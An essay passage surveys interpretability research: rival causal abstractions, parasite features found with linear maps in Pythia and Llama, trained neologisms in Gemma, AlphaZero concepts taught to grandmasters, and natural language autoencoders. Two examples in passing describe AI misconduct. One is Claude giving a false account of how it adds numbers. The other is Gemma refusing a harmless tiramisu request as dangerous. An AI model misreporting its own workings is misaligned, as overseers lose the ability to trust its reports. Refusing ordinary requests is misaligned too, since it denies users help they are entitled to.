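When both inputs are on, the two accounts predict different outputs for setting "both" to 0, and both predictions are correct because they describe different interventions on the network. Holding the count at 2 leaves h1 at 2, and the network outputs 2. Holding "either" at 1 lowers h1 to 1, and the network outputs 1. Each account passes every interchange intervention stated in its own terms.

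Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in small trained networks. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and any one circuit had several valid interpretations. They call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They found both kinds of incompatibility.

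*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that exact agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not show where the detailed model represents each variable of the simpler one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. They also hold that how well an explanation fits a network is well defined. The counting network is consistent with both claims, but it seems to contain at least two explanations that fit equally well. Both can be true, and anyone who knows one can work out the other, much as they could convert a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

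This kind of non-uniqueness does little to weaken the representation view, which needs only one form that people can understand. It does more to weaken claims that a network follows one algorithm and not another, such as the claim that it counts. The lookup network is a more serious problem, because saying that it adds a and b is not another way of saying that it looks up the answer.

### Stones that run programs

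Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar problem for loose theories of what it takes for a physical system to run a program. They argued that if a theory allows any labelling of physical states, nearly everything runs nearly every program. Suppose, for example, that a stone in the sun warms from 10 degrees to 11 and then to 12. Someone could label these states "reads 2", "reads 3" and "answers 5", and claim that the stone has added two numbers.

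David Chalmers replied that a system must have separate parts for the program's variables, and that these parts must affect one another as the program requires. This must also hold for inputs the system could have received but didn't. The stone fails because nobody can give it the numbers 2 and 4 and get a different answer.

Networks can meet this requirement, so Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of the old argument. By their definition, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some acceptable translation of the system. If every translation is acceptable, a network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task.

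They are willing to accept this result. They think a translation that passes the test is enough for implementation, however strange it is, because it lets people control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim about implementation explains much. Other philosophers would rather rule out strange translations from the start, for example by requiring the variables to be natural in some sense, or by relying on an independent theory of what a network's states represent.

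The representation view needs a restriction of one kind or the other. If any translation counts, an understandable form exists for every network that meets the assumptions and has a task with a short algorithm, and we would know this without looking inside the network. The view would then be true but would say nothing about how the network works. (It still would not cover everything a language model does, because that may have no short algorithm.)

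The obvious remedy is to treat the translation as part of the explanation. The eight-layer map that matched an algorithm to an untrained Pythia model is itself a neural network, so an engineer who wanted to know why it translates activations as it does would have another network to explain. She can understand what a linear map does, because it only multiplies and adds, even though it can also contain many numbers (a direction in a layer of 1,000 units is a list of 1,000 numbers). This leaves less room for a long computation to be hidden in the map.

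This also makes the limit view harder to refute. Refuting it requires a simple account of a large model that holds up under intervention. It also requires a translation between the model and the account that is simple enough for the account's steps to take place in the model rather than in the translation.

### Linear maps and parasite features

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps, which excludes many strange translations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that it does not exclude them all. They begin with a thought experiment about a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". The model represents the subject's grammatical number along one direction, where negative values lead to "is" and positive values to "are". Someone then adds a unit that records the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. No later part of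 the model receives input from this unit, so it cannot affect the output.

A linear map can still make gender seem to control the verb. Suppose the map rewrites the activations as gender and "number minus gender". A researcher then takes the gender value from a sentence about a woman and inserts it into one about a man.

| Subject | Gender | Number minus gender | Number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
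| The man | −1 | 0 | −1 | is |
| The woman | 1 | −2 | −1 | is |
| The man, after the swap | 1 | 0 | 1 | are |

The swap keeps "number minus gender" at 0, so changing gender to 1 also changes number to 1. The model now writes "The man next to the counter are", as if it followed a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs, but it has no such rule. The map connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

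They found this parasite in a real Pythia model with a billion weights. Rotations alone had only a modest effect, but a rotation followed by a linear change to just two numbers controlled the verb well. They also prove that linear maps can create a parasite whenever the two directions exist and the model's activations are far enough apart in the right ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets a stricter limit by requiring that the linear maps connecting a network's layers to a simpler model do not magnify their inputs. This limit should make parasites rarer, because many depend on magnifying a small difference. But Sutter and colleagues prove that even rotations, which magnify nothing, can create parasites under stricter conditions.

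It is implausible that a competent language model makes verbs plural after feminine subjects. A more worrying case is a variable that researchers had good reason to expect, such as one for carrying in addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add up to more than 9, so a pupil carries a 1 to the tens. In 18 + 11 = 29, there is nothing to carry. If a model has a variable for carrying, inserting its value from the second sum into the first should lower the answer from 91 to 81.

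Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights gets over 99% of such sums right. Earlier researchers using rotations could not find a carry variable in it, but the slightly more flexible map produced one that passed the test well. Sutter and colleagues then moved the activations to many different points and recorded how the answer changed. One direction separated sums that carry from sums that don't. Moving the activations along a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. They could also connect the carry direction to changes other than ten, which should not be possible if that direction were part of the school method.

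They next removed the two dimensions that the map used. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. If the model relied on this variable to carry, removing them should have caused many more errors. Sutter and colleagues call this strong evidence but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

They compared these results with a genuine feature, the grammatical number of the subject. Before any intervention, the activations for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that lead to singular and plural verbs. With the parasites, the model's ordinary activations lay in a region between the two, where the output did not change.

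Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had earlier described similar illusions, in which an intervention works by activating a normally inactive direction. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction does not by itself make an explanation false. Sutter and colleagues instead think a parasite is false because it joins directions that operate independently in the model, but they find independence hard to define. In the gender case, they rely on knowledge of English grammar, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a distinction that only the model makes.

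### Predictions outside the test

Geiger, Harding and Icard think the best test of whether an account explains anything is whether it predicts what a network will do in new situations. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes and faces are alike. If Geiger, Harding and Icard are right that she judges each pair and compares the judgements, she should also succeed when the faces are replaced with arrows that point up or down. If she fails, the account was at best true of a narrower ability. They cite research that used linear maps to locate variables inside language models. These variables helped predict how the models would perform on variants of a task, such as one that gave prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

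Maps that merely memorise should fail tests on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it with another, interchange intervention accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that software can learn it from limited data or that it will work on unfamiliar inputs. Parasites can still pass these tests, since the maps for gender and carrying worked on test examples that the software had not seen. New examples of the same type will not reveal a parasite if both of its directions behave the same way on them.

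People who explain a network's error as a failure to follow a simple algorithm must already prefer that algorithm to one that fits the network more exactly. Suppose part of a network treats two different objects as the same, and the network then gives the wrong answer. We might naturally say that this part misrepresented the objects. But Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that a more complicated algorithm with the mistake built in would match the network better, and under that algorithm nothing went wrong.

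*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends making the swap itself stricter by assigning each of the algorithm's variables a separate group of low-level variables, penalising accounts that leave out a real causal influence, and intervening on several variables at once. The paper presents these measures as only partial protection against contrived maps. They also cannot distinguish between the two accounts of the counting network, because both give the right output however their two variables are set.

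We could also prefer the account with the shortest total length, counting the algorithm, the translation and any exceptions. This would fit the view of explanation as compression in *Evaluating Explanations*, and would favour the linear map for a trained Pythia model over the eight-layer map for an untrained one. But a map's length depends on how people choose to write it down, and researchers who used probes argued for years about the same trade-off without settling it. A parasite can also be very short, because it needs only two directions.

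No single requirement excludes every false account, so researchers have to combine them. To show that Llama carries the 1, they would need a simple map that works on new sums. Removing the carry variable should also make the model fail on sums that carry, but the variable that passed the swap test failed this removal test. Finally, when the variable has the wrong value without any intervention, the tens digit should be off by one.

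## Concepts that machines use and humans have no words for

A machine concept is a distinction that a model represents and uses, whether or not humans have a word for it. Researchers could look for a carry variable in Llama because they had learned about carrying at school. A trained network may also use many distinctions that nobody has thought of, and researchers cannot search for those in the same way.

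People can recognise things they have no word for. Russian speakers call lighter blue *goluboy* and darker blue *siniy*, while English speakers call both blue. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) uses this example to distinguish having a word from having a representation. An English speaker can see the difference between the two blues and could learn the Russian words from a few examples. If machine concepts are like this, people could learn them once someone pointed them out. The example does not settle whether some machine concepts are permanently closed to humans.

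### Interpretability as communication

In *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) treat a network as something that people need to communicate with, whereas mechanistic interpretability usually treats it as a machine to take apart. They assume that humans and machines divide the world differently, so that some concepts belong only to humans and others only to machines. They expect even concepts that seem shared to differ on close inspection.

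One of their examples is a unit that OpenAI's researchers found in 2017 and called the "sentiment neuron" because its activation roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. That name encourages people to assume that the unit responds to whatever they would call sentiment, while a new name would remind them to check what it responds to.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want researchers to develop neologisms (new words) for machine concepts. A useful word leaves out enough detail to apply in many situations but keeps enough to be informative. Chess players, for example, say "fork" when one piece attacks two others at once, which saves them from describing the position each time. Words also combine, so someone who knows "house" can make sense of "houseboat" and "courthouse".

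Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people may be able to describe anything new in existing words, but they think some descriptions would be too long to use in conversation. This concession weakens the claim in their title. If a long description always exists, new words are very convenient but not strictly necessary. New words would still help people understand models by Wilkenfeld's standard, which favors shorter representations. But a word helps only people who know what it means, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

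Other critics would prefer a complete map of a model's features and circuits, or an exact account with minimal abstraction. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that a complete map is feasible for large models. They add that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand the worm. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the map these critics want would show what each part does as well as how the parts connect. Their reply about abstraction is better, since an exact account could describe layers, units, computer code or atoms, and exactness alone is no reason to choose one over the others.

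### Training a new word into a model

A language model stores an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the network. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add a new token and train only its embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the new token isn't used.

Training uses pairs of responses to requests that contain the word. In each pair, one response has the property the word should stand for and the other lacks it. Training adjusts the word's embedding to make the first response more likely and the second less likely, so the word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the two.

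The first word they trained was for response length. Gemma, a small language model from Google, never met the requirement when asked to "ensure" that a response was, for example, between 600 and 1,000 words long. When the trained word replaced "ensure", many more of its responses did.

A second new word was meant to make Gemma's answers more varied. When the researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. Ten random guesses would find it 69% of the time. With the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more.

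Both words taught the model a human concept, whereas the third was meant to capture what Gemma itself treats as a good response. Gemma answered each request several times and scored its own answers. Training then adjusted the word's embedding to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was "extremely" good in this sense. When asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused because the ingredients might be dangerous. Gemma often gave its lowest scores to refusals.

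The effect on scores was modest. Gemma gave the "extremely good" responses an average of 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not good" ones 3.2. It also tends to give almost anything a 4, so the word may be more useful for producing bad responses than good ones. The researchers learned from it that Gemma scores refusals low, which is easy to say in English. The experiment shows a way to refer to a model's standard, but it did not uncover a concept that people lack.

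### Asking a model what its new word means

In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma to describe such words. They trained a word for each of seven simple properties, such as brevity, flattery and wrong answers. The training used examples of responses with each property but no descriptions of the words. Gemma's description of the word for wrong answers included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

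Claude's false account of how it adds numbers is a reason to test such descriptions. The researchers did this by replacing the word in the request with its description and checking whether Gemma behaved the same way. For each version of the request, the table shows how far Gemma's responses moved from its ordinary ones toward the training examples, as a percentage of the difference between the two. A figure over 100% means the effect was stronger than in the examples.

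| Property | New word | Gemma's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Most of the descriptions worked well. Gemma's worst failure in the table was in describing frequent use of "like". The limits of English can't explain that failure, because the property takes four words to state. So a model's failure to explain one of its concepts is weak evidence that the concept can't be explained in words.

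Gemma had learned a word for single-sentence answers, and it gave "lack" as one of the synonyms. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, reduced the median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, since no English speaker would take it to mean "brief". The models share an unfamiliar use of the word, but the concept it expresses, brevity, is familiar to people.

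### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

A better test would start with a concept that came from the machine. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from its network and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

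The researchers defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can pass on and use, and they assumed that AlphaZero's network represents each concept as a direction in its activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with others that its search had found to be worse. They then looked for a direction that involved as few neurons as possible and along which the activations were higher throughout the preferred continuation than in the worse ones.

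Suppose a layer has three units. After one move, their activations are (2, 5, 1) in the preferred continuation and (2, 3, 4) in a worse one. After the next move, they are (1, 4, 3) and (3, 1, 2). The second unit is higher in the preferred continuation both times, and neither of the other units is consistently higher or lower. The direction (0, 1, 0) is therefore a candidate for the concept behind AlphaZero's plan. Real layers have thousands of units, and the researchers compared each preferred continuation with several worse ones so that fewer directions would fit by accident.

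To find advanced concepts, they used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Teachability.** The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It had to improve more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
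- **Novelty.** The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 18 in every 1,000 candidates survived both stages.

The novelty filter relies on a difference between AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activations for positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters', although AlphaZero's positions were no more varied. However, the filter measures what happens in games rather than what players know, and a grandmaster might understand an idea well but rarely have a chance to use it.

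All four players had held world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
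| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Everyone improved, and the overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores went up for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and went down for two.

One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. A grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn left Black's king weak enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

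The results are encouraging but fragile. There were only four players, and a single puzzle changed a player's success rate by six to eight percentage points. The study also describes no control group of players who saw AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, although Schut and colleagues made that kind of comparison for the artificial student. The grandmasters may therefore have learned only that the answer was likely to be a quiet, counterintuitive move. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this strong already look for such moves. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

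It is also unclear how alien the concepts were. The grandmasters called some of them "not natural", but the concepts often combined familiar elements in unusual ways. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) had earlier found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's representations. They were looking for human concepts, so their study could not show how much else the network represents, but it does suggest that AlphaZero and human players have a good deal in common.

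If the gains were real and specific to the concepts, the grandmasters would have learned something from the machine that nobody could yet put into words. Schut and colleagues tried to describe one of the concepts and warned that their description might not capture it fully. On Stuart's account, the grandmasters' new skill could count as understanding, while Zagzebski would want them to give reasons. Either way, any understanding they gained would be of chess, not of how AlphaZero's network computes its moves.

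### Success through features nobody has recognised

Chess is a favourable case because people have studied it for centuries and can check a plan by playing it out. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) concerns science, where researchers often train networks on data they themselves understand poorly.

Boge thinks present networks have functional concept proxies, parts that perform some of the functions of concepts, but not concepts in the full sense. He adopts a modest account, on which a concept is a fairly stable representation that its owner can revise and recombine with others. For example, a dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat seems to have separate concepts for the animal and the two roles. Boge doesn't credit networks with full concepts because, although they can do many things that would require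 concepts in a person, they also make mistakes that someone with the concept would not make.

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was in fact reacting to unconscious signals from the people watching. Engineers use his name for networks that succeed by relying on an irrelevant quirk of the data, such as the snow behind the wolves. Boge describes the opposite situation, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem. His argument has four steps:

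1. Networks often succeed because they develop proxies for features of their data.
2. Scientists train networks on data too large and complicated for people to understand well.
3. A network may therefore develop proxies for features that are real and reliable, but that no human can easily recognise or has a concept for.
4. Scientists could then make successful predictions without understanding why they succeed, and the network would probably be unable to tell them.

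Boge uses AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to introduce the problem. In a 2020 competition, its second version was as accurate as laboratory measurements for about two thirds of the test proteins. Boge quotes a staff member at Foldit, a game in which people fold proteins, who wrote that the system had not "directly increased our understanding" of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

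The argument shows that a network could succeed in this way, and AlphaFold makes the possibility plausible. But the argument doesn't show that the missing concepts are beyond people, and Boge writes that nobody has the relevant concept "yet". The last step also needs a qualification. AlphaZero could not explain its plans either, but researchers extracted examples from its activations and used them to teach. This worked, to the extent that it did, because the researchers knew the rules of chess and could generate as many positions as they wanted. A biologist may have no comparable way to produce clear examples of a feature she can't recognise.

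Researchers can study such a feature before they know what it means. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a representation by experiment from interpreting it. An engineer might know where a representation occurs, when it is active and what happens when she changes it, without knowing what distinction it encodes. She could predict some effects of interventions and would have a partial causal account, in which one variable has no name.

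### Putting activations into English

One way to find out how much of a model's activity would be left blank in this way is to translate activations into English and see what the translation loses. Natural language autoencoders, introduced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in 2026, do this. As *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, a verbalizer writes a description of a set of activations, and a reconstructor then tries to recover the activations from the description alone. The descriptions are already in English, whereas people have to label a sparse autoencoder's features afterwards.

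Researchers score the reconstruction by the fraction of variance it explains. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activations. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions.

This reward doesn't require the descriptions to mean anything to people. The two parts could use "apple, apple, pear" as a code for French recipes without lowering their score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the developers used an initial training stage and a penalty to keep the descriptions in fluent English. A fluent description can still be misleading, because it may contain enough clues to identify the activations without explaining what they do, just as a passport number identifies a person without describing her.

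An experiment in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows how this might happen. An autoencoder received the activations from 12 consecutive tokens and had to rebuild those of the last token. It explained about 80% of the variance, but its descriptions contained runs averaging 11.2 tokens copied word for word from the text the model was reading, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 64%.

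So a description can get most of its score by quoting the input. A reader then learns what text the model was given but not what the model computed from it. The researchers think this isn't a major problem at present, because the altered version did about as well as the standard one, or better, on most of their other tests. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* also used word analogies to find some systematic structure in the descriptions, which suggests that they are more than arbitrary codes.

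Some of the explained variance comes from quotation, so the 80% figure does not show that 80% of the model's activity can be put into words. The unexplained 20% might be noise, a property that English could describe but the verbalizer missed, or a concept for which no words exist. Variance is also a poor measure of importance, since a small change in activations can have a large effect on the output.

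A second method identifies activations that affect the model's later words. Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced this method, the Jacobian Lens, in 2026, and Pierucci and colleagues summarise it. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a slight change in each input of a calculation changes each output. The lens finds patterns of activation associated with a higher probability of particular words later in the response. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns J-space. They compare it to a global workspace, a term from theories of the mind for a store of information that many mental processes can use.

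J-space is only part of a model's internal activity. It excludes representations that do not make particular words more likely, even if they affect the response in other ways. People may still be able to describe these representations. For example, a model might represent a subject as plural and write "are" without being any more likely to write the word "plural", but linguists have a name for the distinction. Conversely, a pattern that raises the probability of a word may not match what people mean by that word, as in the case of "lack".

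Both methods therefore study what can be put into words from a model's activations, but they don't measure what share of the model's concepts people could understand. Pierucci and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect that language can't capture every possible distinction. Thirty units that are each on or off can be in about a billion combinations. Any way of sorting those combinations into two groups is a possible distinction, and by the counting argument used for incompressible strings, most such distinctions would take about a billion bits to describe. However, a model can use only the distinctions that its weights compute, a tiny fraction of those possible. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses any that people cannot express.

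### Agreement among models

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reject the idea that larger models might gradually come to share all our concepts, closing the gap between human and machine concepts without any new words. Some people expect this because language models once struggled to write a coherent paragraph and now write poetry and computer code. But Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim point out that a meaningless change to a request can still drastically change a model's answer, in ways that people can't make sense of. They also argue that a system that surpasses people will probably have concepts that people lack, which would widen the gap.

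The Platonic Representation Hypothesis concerns only models, but it might seem to support the more hopeful view. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, they converge on one statistical representation of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. If it is true, researchers who learned to interpret one capable model would have a head start on the next.

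Researchers test the hypothesis by giving two models the same items and comparing how each arranges them. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Fabian Gröger and two co-authors found in 2026 that the similarity measures needed correcting for model size. After the correction, the evidence that models converge on the same overall arrangement was much weaker, but models still matched on which items are close neighbours. For example, two models might both place wolves near dogs and organs near pianos, but differ in how far they place animals from instruments. Gröger and his co-authors call their version of the hypothesis the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

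The revised version is less useful for interpreting models. A researcher who found a group of related concepts in one model could reasonably look for a similar group in another, but she could not assume that a map of the first model would apply to the second.

Even complete agreement would not show that humans can follow what the models represent. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models trained separately could converge on a distinction for which people have no adequate description. Many insects see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot see, and the fact that the insects agree does nothing for human eyesight. Gemma and Gemini agree that a "lack" answer is a short one, and English speakers do not. (Both models come from Google, so similar training may explain their agreement.)

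If models with different designs and training data make the same distinction, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run and more likely to reflect something in the world. Pierucci and colleagues mention a hypothesis that features shared by many networks are especially likely to match the responses of human brains. But such a match would not by itself give people a concept they could reason with. To find out whether people can learn a shared machine concept, researchers would have to teach it to them, test them on new cases, and compare them with a control group that studied something else.

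## Whether some concepts are closed to human minds

If people studied a machine concept carefully and still failed the test, they might not have learned it yet, or it might be a concept that no human could learn. People once lacked the concept of a prime number, but a child can now learn it in an afternoon. A dog can learn the way home and the names of its toys, but no amount of teaching will get it to sort numbers into primes and non-primes. People might be just as unable to learn some of a model's concepts. Such concepts would support the limit view even if every description of the model were short.

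### Cognitive closure

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" for this possibility. He defined a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property if its procedures for forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. Like essential opacity, closure depends on the nature of whoever is trying to understand. But a process can be essentially opaque merely because it has too many steps to follow, whereas a mind that is closed to a property cannot form the concept needed to understand it.

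His main example is consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain explains it, and that people's "very cognitive constitution" keeps them from forming a concept of that property. People know consciousness through introspection and the brain through perception, and he thinks neither can reveal what connects the two. According to Diana Pérez, one of his main reasons for believing in closure is that he sees the mind as modular. If the mind consists of specialised faculties, each suited to certain kinds of problem, there may be problems that none of them can solve.

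Neither reason applies easily to neural networks. A researcher can observe a network's activations, its outputs and everything in between by the same methods, so she doesn't have to connect what she learns by introspection with what she learns by perception. The worry about modules is more general, but people often use one faculty to do another's job. For example, they draw a graph to judge by eye whether prices are rising faster than before.

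Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses being unable to grasp an answer intuitively with being unable to reach it at all. People might be unable to grasp a theory intuitively and still be able to state, test and use it. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, for example, but a student can work out that it has 16 corners. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn's reasons show at most that people can't grasp certain answers intuitively. The dispute is still open. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) defends McGinn against another critic, Uriah Kriegel.

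Language may be another closed subject. Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, credits Descartes with noticing that what people say is constantly new and suits their circumstances, although the circumstances do not cause it. In The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, Moro says humans may never understand this creativity.

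Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which seem to be within reach of ideas that people already understand fairly well, and mysteries, which are as obscure now as when someone first asked them. He accepts that the division partly reflects a subjective judgement about what present ideas can achieve. A mystery may therefore be closed to humans, or solving it may only require a new idea.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. A monkey can't understand the answer to a question about electrons, but it can't understand the question either. People do understand the questions whose answers are supposed to be beyond them. Language also lets them understand an unlimited number of new sentences, perhaps including the ones that state the answers.

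Understanding a question suggests that we could understand its answer, but doesn't guarantee it. A four-year-old can ask why the sky is blue long before she can follow the answer. The inference is even weaker for machine concepts, because researchers can ask what any direction in a network represents without having any idea of the distinction involved.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch holds almost the opposite view, that humans can in principle understand anything that can be explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who draw on his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, compare this with the way any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. A phone could simulate a supercomputer, though very slowly. If some minds are universal explainers in the same way, each can understand anything that another can, and faster machines would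 have no concepts that these minds couldn't understand.

The comparison suggests an argument in four steps:

1. A person with enough time, pencils and paper can carry out any computation.
2. A machine grasps a concept by carrying out some computation.
3. So a person could carry out that computation.
4. So a person could grasp the concept.

The last step does not follow, because a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Someone who did AlphaZero's arithmetic by hand would find its moves without any idea why they were good. A defender of Deutsch could reply that people don't have to imitate the machine, because they can invent and test their own explanations. But this assumes that people can invent every explanation they need, which is what the argument was supposed to show. Alan Turing proved that universal computers are possible by describing one. Nobody has given a similar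 proof for universal explainers, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave even the definition of one to later work.

A result about computation gives Deutsch some support. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) cites research showing that any function a computer can evaluate efficiently breaks down into smaller functions that each depend on only a few variables. The number of these smaller functions grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For example, whether an odd number of 1,000 switches are on depends on every switch, but a person can work it out in 1,000 easy steps by starting with "even" and changing her answer at each switch that is on.

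So no single step in a network has to be too complicated for a human mind. If people can't grasp one of the network's concepts, it must be because they can't tell what the intermediate results mean, or can't see how a very large number of them fit together. Many intermediate results in a trained network may lack the clear meaning that each one has in the example of the switches ("odd so far").

### Distinctions that researchers can locate but not express

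Pierucci and colleagues call a distinction a xeno-representation if a model represents and uses it but no adequate human concept for it is available. They contrast this with other ways an AI system might seem alien, such as being far more capable than people, having different goals, or thinking of ideas that nobody else would have had. People could still understand all of these once someone described them.

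Novelty alone is not enough either. A mermaid is a new combination of familiar parts, and anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand it. Pierucci and colleagues contrast this with the midpoint between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what mathematical systems can prove about themselves. People have no concept of something halfway between the two. A model that represents both as lists of numbers can average them:

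midpoint = ½ × (numbers for love) + ½ × (numbers for the theorem)

Any two lists of numbers have a midpoint, so its existence shows nothing about the model's concepts. The midpoint between Paris and Rome is in the Alps, whether or not anyone lives there. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and would count the midpoint as a representation only if it were stable and the model used it in later computation.

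Researchers can identify a representation before they can say what it means, and their main test is an intervention. If Z is the suspected representation, z its usual value on some input and Y something measurable in the model's behaviour, researchers check whether

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)).

The word "do" means that someone sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur, so the formula means that moving Z slightly from its usual value changes how likely Y is. Researchers should also push the activations equally far in random directions, since any large disturbance might change Y. They should look for candidates in one dataset and test them in another, because a search through thousands of candidates will turn up some striking effects by chance.

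None of this requires knowing what Z means, and Y need not be meaningful either. In one of Pierucci and colleagues' invented examples, a representation makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a response both contain the letter *a*. This would be a strange thing for a model to represent, but people can understand it because one sentence is enough to describe it. In another example, a model treats several unrelated internal states as interchangeable. Researchers can confirm this by swapping the states, but they can't find any property the states share. Nobody has yet shown that a trained model contains a representation like these.

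Researchers could also mistake a meaningless feature for an alien concept. The parasite features that Sutter and colleagues found had repeatable effects on a model's output, although they joined two directions that the model kept separate. A researcher who found one without knowing how it arose might look for its meaning for years and then conclude that it was alien. Pierucci and colleagues also recommend removing a candidate to see whether the model gets worse, which should catch many parasites. For example, removing the supposed carry variable from Llama barely affected its sums.

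Interpretability researchers keep finding familiar things in models, such as sentiment, refusal and grammatical number, which might suggest that models contain little else. Pierucci and colleagues answer that the methods favour familiar findings. Probes need labelled examples, and researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder's features by whether people can label them. This criticism is fair, but it only weakens the case against xeno-representations and is not evidence that they exist.

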